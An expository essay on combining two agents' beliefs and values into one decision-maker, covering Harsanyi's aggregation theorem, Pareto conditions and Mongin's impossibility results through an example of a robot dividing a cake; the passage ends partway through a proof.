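# Combining two agents' beliefs and values into one decision-maker

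## What would it take for two agents to act as one?

Bayesian preference aggregation, a part of decision theory and social choice theory, studies how to combine several agents into one decision-maker. Each agent has beliefs about the world and values for how things turn out, and the combined decision-maker must choose on behalf of them all. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, observes that social scientists routinely treat households, firms and governments as single rational agents, often without modelling the people inside. He gives two reasons to ask whether such an agent is possible. One is to justify this practice. The other is practical, since a planner or representative may have to construct a single set of preferences from the conflicting attitudes of known people.

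The classical theorems of welfare economics assume that buyers and sellers are certain of what they trade and agree on what it is, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. The economist John Harsanyi introduced uncertainty in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955. His best-known result is that a group whose members assign the same probabilities to events should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Forty years later, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved that when members differ in both beliefs and values, the group has almost no option except to copy one of them. Stating either result precisely requires some formal definitions.

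A *member* is one of the two agents to be combined, and the *joint agent* is the single decision-maker that results. Two members are enough to raise the difficulties of combining agents. States that sign a treaty and companies that form a joint venture commit to one course of action while forecasting the future differently. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what acting as one would take in such arrangements and in AI systems that serve several people at once. The same question arises when a person and an AI system work so closely that they produce a single stream of decisions, with the AI system as one of the members.

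### Beliefs, values and expected utility

The example used throughout comes from Critch and Russell. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it for them after seeing it. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice or to Bob, or cut it in half. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about what colour it will be. Alice believes there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows the other's values and beliefs, and they still disagree.

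An agent, in this theory, is a pair. It has a probability for each state of the world (the cake is red, the cake is green) and a utility for each outcome (whole, half, none), and it ranks options by expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, then add. For an option that leads to outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the expected utility is

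$$p_1U(x_1) + \dots + p_kU(x_k).$$

A coin toss for the whole cake is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 to Alice. Half a cake for certain is worth 20, so she would rather have the half.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained what a seemingly arbitrary number like 20 can mean. They began with preferences over *lotteries*, options whose outcomes have stated odds, and imposed four axioms. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, its comparisons are transitive. Third, if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Fourth, if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers the first when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility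 function.

The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. We set Alice's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 30, then offer her a choice between half a cake for certain and a gamble on the whole cake. Half a cake has utility 20 for her if she is indifferent between the two when the chance of winning is two-thirds, because 20 is two-thirds of 30. The choice of 0 and 30 is arbitrary. As Mongin and Pivato note, the functions that represent the same preferences as $U$ are exactly those of the form $aU + b$ with $a$ positive. Doubling Alice's utilities and adding 100 gives 100, 140 and 160, and she would still make the same choices.

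Utility therefore has no natural scale, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and each member's scale is chosen separately. A whole cake may be worth 30 to Alice and 30 to Bob, but this doesn't mean they would enjoy it equally, because their choices contain no information about how their enjoyment compares. Anyone who adds Alice's utility to Bob's must first decide how much a unit of hers counts relative to a unit of his.

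### Known odds and matters of opinion

Economists call a situation "risk" when the odds are given, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" when they are not, as in a horse race, where two well-informed people can back different horses. Mongin and Pivato admit that this usage clashes with ordinary language. The cake's colour is a case of uncertainty in this sense.

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the theory for this second situation in 1954. His options are *acts*, which assign an outcome to every state of the world, with no probabilities attached. "The whole cake to Alice if it is red, the whole cake to Bob if it is green" is an act, and so is "cut it in half whatever the colour". From axioms on an agent's preferences over acts, Savage derived a utility function and a probability function together. The utility function again has no natural zero or unit, but the probabilities are absolutely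 unique, as Mongin (2015) notes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Different agents may satisfy every axiom and still have different probabilities, which causes most of the trouble in this subject.

Preferences alone can reveal a belief. This is easy to see in a simpler version of the theory that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave in 1963, in which an act can lead to a lottery with known odds in each state. If Alice is indifferent between getting the whole cake if it turns out red and getting a ticket with a 90% chance of winning the whole cake, then her probability for red is 90%.

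This inference works only if a whole cake is worth as much to Alice when it is red as when it is green. That is the assumption of *state-independent utility*, that utility depends only on the outcome and not on which state of the world produced it. Suppose a third person, Carol, thinks red and green equally likely but values red cakes much more than green ones. A whole red cake is worth 54 to her and half a red cake 36; a whole green cake is worth 6 and half a green cake 4; no cake is worth 0. Getting a whole cake if it is red then adds 0.5 × 54 = 27 to Carol's expected utility and 0.9 × 30 = 27 to Alice's. Getting a whole cake if it is green adds 3 for each of them. Half a cake adds 18 for each if it is red and 2 if it is green. Alice and Carol therefore rank every possible act identically, so nobody could tell from their choices alone which of them thinks red is more likely and which values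 red cakes more.

The axiom theorists use here requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state that it does not treat as impossible. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* states it formally. Carol satisfies the axiom, since she too prefers more cake to less in either colour. A further convention excludes her numbers by requiring the utilities, as well as the rankings, to be the same in each state. With this convention, the probabilities are unique. Mongin grants that choosing this convention is to some extent question-begging, a point he credits to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

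The axiom itself is also implausible in some cases. The standard example divides the future into "the agent lives" and "the agent dies", and few people value the same sum of money equally in both. Insurance economics has many milder examples. The assumption is harmless in the cake story, which stipulates that neither member cares about colour, but in other cases it has to be argued for.

### Two demands on the joint agent

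In Mongin's illustration, an insurer is thinking of selling a new kind of policy and consults a panel of experts. He does not know how to extract their probabilities, but he can ask them to rank the possible versions of the policy. He must then combine their rankings into one of his own. Two requirements for that ranking seem natural, and the theory studies what follows from imposing both.

One requirement is that the joint agent should itself maximise expected utility, with a single probability function and a single utility function. The members meet this standard, so it would be strange to exempt the agent that acts for them. Dietrich requires a fully rational agent to rank options coherently at any given moment and also to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. When it learns something, it rules out the states that the new information excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest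 to sum to one, leaving its utilities unchanged. He argues that a group that revises in some other way reverses its own preferences partway through a plan, and that an outsider can get it to accept a series of bets on which it is certain to lose overall. This requirement needs its own defence, however, because, as Mongin points out, one can accept Bayesian rationality as the standard for individuals and still ask why whoever decides for them should be subject to it.

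The other requirement is the *Pareto condition*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If both members have the same preference between two options, the joint agent must have it too. This is appealing because the joint agent exists to act for these two people, so when they agree, there seems to be no one else on whose behalf it could refuse. The condition has stronger and weaker versions, and the theorems depend on which one is used. In the table, $f$ and $g$ are any two options.

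| Condition | If, between $f$ and $g$, | then the joint agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | both members are indifferent | is indifferent |
| Weak Pareto | both members strictly prefer $f$ | strictly prefers $f$ |
| Strict Pareto | neither member prefers $g$, and at least one strictly prefers $f$ | strictly prefers $f$ |
| Strong Pareto | either of the situations for Pareto indifference or strict Pareto holds | responds as that condition requires |

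A joint agent that copied Alice's beliefs and values would satisfy weak Pareto, because Alice prefers whatever both members prefer. It would satisfy Pareto indifference for the same reason. Social choice theorists call a member in Alice's position a *dictator*. This arrangement fails strong Pareto, however. For example, Alice is indifferent between an even split of the cake and a lottery that gives her the whole cake two times in three and Bob the whole cake otherwise, because each is worth 20 to her. Bob prefers the split, which is worth 20 to him, to the lottery, which is worth only 10. Strong Pareto therefore requires the joint agent to prefer the split, but a copy of Alice would be indifferent.

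Mongin shows that, in Anscombe and Aumann's setting with state-independent utility, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference if there is at least one pair of options that all members strictly rank the same way. In that case, anyone who requires the group to follow its members' shared strict preferences must also require it to be indifferent between two options whenever all the members are.

### Before and after the uncertainty resolves

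So far "preference" could have meant a preference over acts or a preference over outcomes. Alice forms her preferences over acts while the colour is still unknown, and they depend on her probabilities. Her preferences over outcomes are the ones she would have with the cake in front of her, and they don't depend on her probabilities. Mongin and Pivato use the customary terms *ex ante* for preferences before the uncertainty resolves and *ex post* for preferences after it. Each Pareto condition therefore has two versions, one for agreement about acts and one for agreement about outcomes.

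The distinction leads to two ways of building a joint agent. An ex ante method takes each member's expected utility as that member computes it and adds the results with weights:

$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B].$$

Here $E_A$ is an expectation under Alice's probabilities and $E_B$ is one under Bob's, so the formula uses no common belief. An ex post method first merges the members' utilities into one utility function $U_0$ and chooses one probability function, then computes the expectation $E_0[U_0]$. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) proposes a rule that contains both quantities as separate components.

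Dietrich retells a story about two gentlemen who have to decide whether to fight a duel. For each of them, victory is worth 1 and not fighting is worth 0. Defeat is worth −5 to the first, who is afraid of dying, and 0 to the second, who is reckless. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning. The first gentleman's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and the second's is 0.85. Both want to fight, so an ex ante sum, which adds their expected utilities with positive weights, also favours fighting.

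We can instead merge the utilities and probabilities before calculating the expected utility. Averaging the utilities makes a victory for the first gentleman worth 0.5 and a victory for the second worth −2. Averaging the probabilities gives each man an even chance. The merged expected utility of the duel is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75, so the joint agent calls off a fight that both members want, which violates the ex ante Pareto condition. If the two men had agreed on the odds, the order of the steps would not have mattered, because averaging two expectations under the same probabilities gives the same number as taking the expectation of the average.

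The cake example has the same structure with less at stake. A *policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the robot will do on each thing it might see. Consider the policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% confident that the cake is red, so the policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to her. Bob is just as confident that it is green, so the policy is also worth 27 to him. An even split is worth 20 to each, so both strictly prefer the policy, and under the ex ante version of weak Pareto the joint agent must prefer it too. Ex post, once the cake's colour is known, they have no shared preference for the joint agent to respect, because Alice and Bob rank the three possible divisions in opposite orders whichever colour it is.

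## If the two agree about the facts, what must the joint agent maximise?

Suppose Alice and Bob come to agree that there is a 90% chance the cake will be red. They then also agree on the probability of each outcome of every act. For example, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green is a lottery that Alice has a 90% chance of winning. Because the odds can now be treated as known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are enough. The joint agent can use the same odds as Alice and Bob, so only their values remain to be combined.

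Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that there is essentially one way to combine them. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be utility functions for Alice and Bob, and let $U_0$ be one for the joint agent. Suppose that all three agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over the same set of lotteries, and that the joint agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both members are. Then there are numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

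$$U_0(x) = a\,U_A(x) + b\,U_B(x) + c.$$

The constant $c$ adds the same amount to every option and never affects a choice. The joint agent therefore maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights $a$ and $b$. Harsanyi described the philosophical assumptions behind this result as "almost trivial", in a passage that Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes. The conclusion is not trivial, since it rules out every other formula one might have tried, such as multiplying the two utilities or attending only to whichever member is worse off. (Harsanyi also had a separate argument for adding utilities, the impartial-observer theorem, which asks what someone would choose with an equal chance of being any member of the group.)

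### The proof

A small example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose the robot has a fourth option, throwing the cake away, which is worth 0 to both members. One lottery is a fair coin toss for the whole cake, which is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each member. In another, the robot cuts the cake in half with probability 3/4 and throws it away with probability 1/4, which is worth 0.75 × 20 = 15 to each. Both members are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the joint agent must be indifferent too.

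Set the joint agent's utility for a wasted cake at 0, and write $30a$ and $30b$ for its utilities when Alice or Bob gets the whole cake. The coin toss is then worth $15a + 15b$ to the joint agent. Three-quarters of its utility for an even split must equal the same amount, so the split is worth $20a + 20b$. This is the weighted sum of the members' utilities for half a cake, although nobody put a weighted sum into the premises. (The fourth option matters here. With only the original three divisions, no two different lotteries are equally good for both members, and Pareto indifference has nothing to apply to.)

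De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove the general result geometrically. With two members, we can draw their argument as a graph, plotting each lottery as a point with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The certain outcomes in the cake example are the points (30, 0), (20, 20), (0, 30) and (0, 0). If we run one lottery with probability $t$ and another with probability $1 - t$, the mixture's point lies on the line segment between theirs, at a position that depends on $t$. The set of all points therefore contains the whole segment between any two of its members, which makes it *convex*. In the cake example, the set is the four-sided figure with the four certain outcomes as its corners.

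If two lotteries map to the same point, Alice is indifferent between them and so is Bob. By Pareto indifference, the joint agent must be indifferent too, so both lotteries have the same expected joint utility. The joint agent's expected utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as a function $g(u_A, u_B)$ of the members' two expected utilities.

The joint agent also maximises expected utility, so its value for a mixture is the same mixture of its values. For any two points $u$ and $v$ in the figure,

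$$g(tu + (1-t)v) = t\,g(u) + (1-t)\,g(v).$$

We can picture $g$ as the height of a surface above the sheet of paper. The equation requires this surface to be straight above every segment in the figure, so it must be a plane. To see why, we can choose three points that are not in a line and lay a plane through their heights. Every point inside the triangle is a mixture of its corners, so its height is on the plane. For a point outside the triangle, we can draw a segment from it to a point inside. The surface is straight above the whole segment and lies on the plane above the part in the triangle, so the outside point's height is on the plane too.

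The equation of a plane is $g(u_A, u_B) = a\,u_A + b\,u_B + c$. Applying it to outcomes that are certain gives Harsanyi's formula. If all the points lie on a line, for example because the members have identical or exactly opposite preferences, many planes fit. The formula still holds, but the weights are not unique.

Harsanyi's own proof needed an extra assumption that he did not state until 1992. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains that he assumed any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The cake example violates this assumption because Alice and Bob can't both have the whole cake. The geometric proof doesn't need the assumption.

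The argument requires shared beliefs, because the mixture lies on the straight line only if $t$ is the same number for Alice, for Bob and for the joint agent. Zuber proves an impossibility result for a wider class of preferences, with an exception when everyone involved maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

### What each Pareto condition adds

Pareto indifference alone allows some perverse joint agents. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a joint agent could maximise *minus* the sum of its members' utilities. It would be indifferent whenever they both were, as the condition requires, but it would prefer throwing the cake away to letting either of them eat any. To rule this out, we must also require the joint agent to follow its members' shared preferences.

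Besides the conditions in the earlier table, De Meyer and Mongin use *Pareto weak preference*, the condition that if each member finds $f$ at least as good as $g$, so does the joint agent. Some of their results also assume *minimum agreement*, which requires at least one pair of options that both members strictly rank the same way. The cake example has such a pair, since both members prefer an even split to a coin toss for the whole cake.

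| Conditions on the joint agent | Weights in the sum |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | zero or positive |
| Weak Pareto, with minimum agreement | zero or positive, and not both zero |
| Strict Pareto, with minimum agreement | both positive |
| Strong Pareto | both positive |

The figure shows why $a$ and $b$ have these signs. Moving straight up from a point in the middle is better for Bob and makes no difference to Alice, and it changes the joint agent's utility by $b$ for every unit that Bob gains. Pareto weak preference rules out a decrease, so $b$ cannot be negative. If strong Pareto also holds, the utility has to increase, so $b$ must be positive. Moving to the right gives the same results for $a$.

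De Meyer and Mongin also show by counterexample why minimum agreement matters. If Alice and Bob have exactly opposite preferences, they never share a strict preference, so weak Pareto and strict Pareto never apply. A joint agent can then satisfy both conditions while maximising something that neither member cares about. If Bob is instead indifferent between all options, a joint agent that always does the opposite of what Alice wants satisfies weak Pareto, because Bob never strictly prefers anything. It also satisfies Pareto indifference. Strong Pareto excludes this joint agent, as well as a dictator, who would have weight 1 while the other member had weight 0.

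Conversely, every weighted sum with two positive weights satisfies strong Pareto. Strong Pareto and expected utility together therefore require only that each member's weight be positive.

### The cake with shared beliefs

Dividing both weights by their total changes none of the joint agent's choices, so we can call Alice's weight $w$ and Bob's $1 - w$. The joint agent then values the three divisions of the cake as follows:

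- the whole cake to Alice: $30w$
- an even split: $20w + 20(1 - w) = 20$
- the whole cake to Bob: $30(1 - w)$

Giving Alice the whole cake beats splitting it when $30w$ is more than 20, which happens when $w$ is above 2/3. Giving Bob the whole cake is best when $w$ is below 1/3. For weights in between, the robot cuts the cake in half. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the joint agent is indifferent between the two tied divisions and any lottery over them.

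The cake's colour no longer matters, because a policy that depends on it gives an average of the three values above, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob was worth 27 to each of them when they disagreed, but is now worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. With equal weights, this policy is worth 15 to the joint agent, while splitting the cake is worth 20.

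The split wins over such a wide range of weights because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one to each member. If half a cake were worth only 10 to each member, no weights would select the split, because the better of the two whole-cake options is worth at least 15 whatever $w$ is. A joint agent of this kind compromises only when its members' attitudes to gambles make compromise attractive.

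### Objections from fairness

Suppose that the robot cannot cut the cake and that Alice and Bob have equal weights. Giving the cake to Alice, giving it to Bob, and tossing a fair coin to decide are each worth 15 to the joint agent. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to this indifference. Only the coin gives both of them a chance, so it seems that the joint agent ought to prefer it.

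Diamond objects to applying the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, usually called *independence*, to the group. If two options are equally good, independence implies that a lottery between them is exactly as good as either one. Someone who agrees with Diamond could have the joint agent multiply the members' expected utilities instead. The coin toss then scores 15 × 15 = 225, and giving the cake to either member scores 30 × 0 = 0. This joint agent follows every strict preference that its members share and is indifferent whenever they both are. The proof rules it out only at the last step, which requires the surface to be flat.

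Harsanyi replied in 1975 that independence applies to social decisions just as it does to individual ones, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose a joint agent strictly prefers a coin toss to either fixed award. If Alice wins the toss, the agent must hand her the cake, but that is a fixed award, so it would rather toss again. To stop, it has to treat "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "Alice gets the cake". Its preference for the toss then doesn't violate independence, because the options are no longer the ones in Diamond's example. The drawback of this defence is that if we may always redescribe outcomes by how they came about, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom.

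For a joint agent with two known members, the redescription seems reasonable if it comes from the members. If Alice and Bob care about having had a fair chance, their utilities are higher for a cake awarded by a toss, and the joint agent will toss the coin. If neither cares, it's hard to say for whose sake it should toss. But the tie in Diamond's example makes his objection look milder than it is. If Alice's weight is raised to 0.51, giving her the cake is worth 15.3 and the toss is worth only 15, so the joint agent won't toss. If more uncuttable cakes arrive and each is worth as much to the members as the last, Alice gets all of them.

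Egalitarians have a different complaint, about Pareto indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof of the theorem uses a pair of lotteries, restated here with cake. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob each get half a cake or both get nothing. In the second, it decides which of them gets half a cake while the other gets nothing. Each member has an even chance of half a cake in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires the joint agent to be indifferent between them, even though Alice and Bob end up equal only in the first. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions of this kind.

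This objection works only if the group values equality over and above anything its members value. If Bob himself would feel bad about eating while Alice has nothing, he is not indifferent between the lotteries, and the condition no longer applies. Hänni suggests that some collectives may reasonably have preferences that they do not hold on their members' behalf. A country or a church might be like that, but a joint agent whose only purpose is to act for Alice and Bob has less reason to have such preferences.

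### Utility and welfare

Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a foundation. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and he had derived a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that these utilities are the wrong thing to sum. In Greaves's account of the objection, "well-being" already has a quantitative meaning, and Harsanyi never showed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility agrees with it.

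Alice's utility from cake may differ from her enjoyment of it. Half a cake has two-thirds of the utility of a whole one for her. It might also give her two-thirds of the enjoyment, or it might give her exactly half the enjoyment while she dislikes taking risks with her enjoyment. Her choices between lotteries are the same in both cases.

The difference between utility and well-being is serious for an ethical theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case in which everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Maximising the sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The theorem leads to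 utilitarianism only with the added assumption that an option is better for a person exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with the philosopher John Broome that this assumption is implausible at first sight, since it implies that taking a fair double-or-nothing bet on one's whole well-being is exactly as good as refusing it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could rank how well off someone was, but they had no settled way to say that one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi supplied a reasonable way to make a vague quantity precise, and did not confuse utility with some other well-defined quantity. Greaves thinks the remaining dispute is about the meaning of words.

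None of this affects the theorem as a result about joint decision-makers, because the proof doesn't mention welfare. It takes two sets of preferences and shows what a third must look like to be coherent and follow the other two where they agree. Hänni reads the theorem as a result about rational agents who decide together, and suggests applying it to a family or to the European Union acting for its member states.

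The objection still leaves a practical oddity. Suppose Alice and Bob were less averse to risk, so that half a cake had utility 16 for each instead of 20. The joint agent would then cut the cake only for weights between about 0.47 and 0.53. Their attitudes to risk therefore affect how the joint agent divides a cake even when no gamble is involved. Alice and Bob may find this strange, but they must accept it if they accept the premises.

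### What a weight means

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. The instruction to count Alice and Bob equally by setting both weights to 1/2 is incomplete.

If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by three, his choices stay the same, but a whole cake is now worth 90 to him and half a cake 60. With weights of 1/2, giving Alice the cake is worth 15, the split is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40, and giving Bob the cake is worth 45, so Bob gets the whole cake. The decision has changed even though the weights and both members' preferences are the same. To restore the original decision, we would need to give Alice a weight of 3/4 and Bob 1/4. Changing the zero of a scale doesn't affect the decision, because it adds the same amount to every option.

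Only the product of a weight and a unit affects what the joint agent does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore choose the units so that both weights are 1, which turns the weighted sum into a plain sum. But this sum need not treat the members equally in any ordinary sense, because the weights are now built into the units.

The same problem came up with Carol, whose choices could not separate her probabilities from her utilities. The resemblance is mathematical, since De Meyer and Mongin show that their result about groups also yields Anscombe and Aumann's theory of individual belief. If we treat each state of the world as a "member" whose utility is what the agent would get in that state, the weights in the sum are the agent's probabilities. Just as we had to assume that a cake is worth the same in every state to identify those probabilities, we need a comparable assumption about what a unit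 of utility is worth across people to identify Alice's and Bob's weights.

Harsanyi accepted that we may lack the facts to make such comparisons. He argued that anyone who satisfies his premises must act *as if* they were making them, just as an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms must act as if it had probabilities. A joint agent that accepts a loss of 1 unit of utility for Alice only when Bob gains at least 2 is treating 1 unit of Alice's utility as worth 2 of Bob's, whether or not anybody has compared their feelings.

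One popular way to fix the units is to rescale each member's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and then add them with equal weights. Mongin and Pivato call this rule relative utilitarian. Under it, the robot should split the cake evenly. But the answer depends on which outcomes are on the list, including outcomes that are not available. Suppose the list also includes a larger cake that the robot does not have today, worth 90 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Bob's rescaled utility then falls to 1/3 for the whole ordinary cake and 2/9 for half of it. The totals are now 1 for giving Alice the whole cake, 8/9 for the split and 1/3 for giving Bob the whole cake, so the robot should give it all to Alice.

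Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed pair of utility functions, so the weights can change whenever Alice or Bob acquires new tastes. Mongin answers this by studying rules that produce a joint ranking for every possible pair of utility functions. He requires the joint ranking of any two options to depend only on the utilities the members give those two options. If the rule also satisfies Pareto indifference and the joint agent maximises expected utility, the same weights must apply to every pair of utility functions, as long as there are enough different lotteries. Equal weights follow only if we add a symmetry condition, that swapping the members' utility functions doesn't change the joint ranking.

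Mongin's requirement refers to the utility numbers themselves, so it is clear only once someone has chosen the units. Alice and Bob could satisfy every premise of Harsanyi's theorem and still disagree over whether the robot should cut the cake. They would have to agree on the units and the weights by some other means, such as bargaining.

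## Why does this break down when they disagree about the facts?

Now suppose Alice and Bob go back to their original opinions, so that she is 90% sure the cake is red and he is 90% sure it is green. The obvious compromise is to average their probabilities and their utilities. The joint agent then assigns a 50% probability to red. A whole cake for either member is worth 15 to it and an even split is worth 20, so it splits the cake.

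Yet both members would rather bet on the colour, with Alice getting the cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. Each values the bet at 27 and the split at 20. The joint agent values the bet at 15 and rejects it, so averaging violates weak Pareto, as it did with the duel.

We can see where the 15 comes from by multiplying out the two averages. For any option,

$$E_0[U_0] = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(E_A[U_A] + E_B[U_B] + E_A[U_B] + E_B[U_A]\big).$$

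The first two terms are the members' own expected utilities, which are 27 each for the bet. The other two terms, which carry half the weight, pair one member's probabilities with the other's utilities, in combinations that neither member holds. Bob's expected utility from the bet is only 0.1 × 30 = 3 under Alice's probabilities, and Alice's is also 3 under Bob's. The joint agent therefore assesses the bet at 15, the average of 27, 27, 3 and 3.

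Changing the weights or the probability doesn't help much. If the two utilities have equal weights, the bet is worth 15 whatever probability the joint agent gives to red. The bet can beat the split only if one member's weight is above 2/3, and the joint agent then considers giving that member the whole cake, whatever its colour, at least as good as the bet.

The problem also arises in choices that aren't bets. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts an example that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Two people must choose between options $x$ and $y$. One gives the two possible states probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Their utilities are as follows.

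| | $x$ in state 1 | $x$ in state 2 | $y$ in state 1 | $y$ in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| The other | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The person in the top row has an expected utility of 4.4 for $x$ and 5.0 for $y$. The other person has 4.1 for $x$ and 6.9 for $y$, so both choose $y$. But the two people's average utility is higher for $x$ than for $y$ in each state, so a joint agent with these averaged utilities chooses $x$ no matter how it merges the probabilities.

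### Choices that affect only one member

More careful mergers don't avoid these failures either. To see why, we can bring back the option of throwing the cake away, which is worth 0 to both members. It lets us construct choices in which only one of them has a stake.

Suppose the robot can give the cake to Bob if it is green and throw it away if it is red, or do the reverse. Alice gets nothing either way, so she is indifferent. Bob values the first policy at 27 and the second at 3. Strict Pareto therefore requires the joint agent to prefer the first policy, and also to prefer giving Bob a cake to wasting one. The joint agent can satisfy both requirements only if it thinks the cake is more likely to be green than red.

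With Alice in Bob's place, the robot can give her the cake if it is red and throw it away if it is green, or do the reverse. By the same reasoning, the joint agent must think that red is more likely than green, which contradicts what it must think in Bob's case.

When only Alice or only Bob has a stake, the joint agent has to choose according to that person's beliefs. It cannot do this in both cases with a single probability for red, no matter how it arrived at its probabilities or utilities.

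### Three theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that combine members' beliefs and values into one belief and one set of values for the group. They assumed that the group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that it never selects an option when every member prefers another. They proved that under these conditions the procedure for merging beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the same member's belief.

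The assumption that beliefs and values are merged separately looks like the weak point. It prevents the group from adjusting its probability for red based on what Alice and Bob want, and one might hope that a procedure that considers beliefs and values together would do better.

In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked whether any agent, however constructed, could maximise expected utility and respect the shared preferences of two given agents. Working in Anscombe and Aumann's setting and assuming state-independent utility, they found no compromise between two agents who differ in both beliefs and values. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they examined whether state-dependent utility would change the answer.

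Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the impossibility to groups of any size and to Savage's theory, which has no lotteries. Like Seidenfeld and his colleagues, he considered one fixed set of members and assumed nothing about what the group would do if its members were different. Savage's axioms require events to be divisible into ever smaller parts, so there must be infinitely many states. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (Mongin 1998) returns to Anscombe and Aumann's setting and allows a finite number of states, such as two colours of cake.

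The 1998 paper distinguishes several kinds of dictator. Alice is a *probability dictator* if the joint agent has her probabilities, and a *utility dictator* if it has her utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. If she is both, she is an *overall dictator*, and the joint agent chooses exactly as she would. She is an *inverse utility dictator* if the joint agent has her utilities with the sign reversed. If it also has her probabilities, she is an *inverse overall dictator*, and the joint agent uses her beliefs to do the opposite of what she wants.

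For two members, the theorem is short. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the joint agent all satisfy Anscombe and Aumann's axioms with state-independent utility. Suppose also that Alice and Bob have different probabilities, and that neither's utility function is an affine transform of the other's. (An affine transform multiplies a function by a constant and adds another. Here the multiplier may be negative, so the condition rules out opposite values as well as identical ones.) Then:

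- Pareto indifference holds only if one member is an overall dictator or an inverse overall dictator.
- Weak Pareto holds only if one member is an overall dictator.
- Neither strict Pareto nor strong Pareto can hold.

The last line is worse than dictatorship, because even a copy of one member fails these two conditions and no joint agent is left.

Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the founding result of social choice theory, also leads to a dictator. As Metschl recalls, however, Arrow allowed only rankings, with no way to compare one person's gains with another's. Harsanyi avoided a dictator by using utilities, which carry more information. More information about utilities does not help when the two agents disagree about the facts. The theorem for that case does not restrict the weights in advance, so even a perfect method of comparing Alice's enjoyment with Bob's would leave the result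 unchanged.

### The proof for two members

The argument begins with the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem. That proof mixes lotteries by tossing a coin, and it needs everyone to agree about the coin. Alice and Bob disagree about cakes but not about coins, so we can mix *acts* in the same way and plot each act by the expected utility that each member assigns to it. Pareto indifference then implies that the joint agent's expected utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. If we set every agent's utility for a wasted cake at 0, the constant is 0 too:

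$$E_0[U_0] = a\,E_A[U_A] + b\,E_B[U_B].$$

Next, take an act that gives outcome $x$ in one state $s$ and wastes the cake in every other state. Only state $s$ contributes to the expectations, so

$$p_0(s)\,U_0(x) = a\,p_A(s)\,U_A(x) + b\,p_B(s)\,U_B(x),$$

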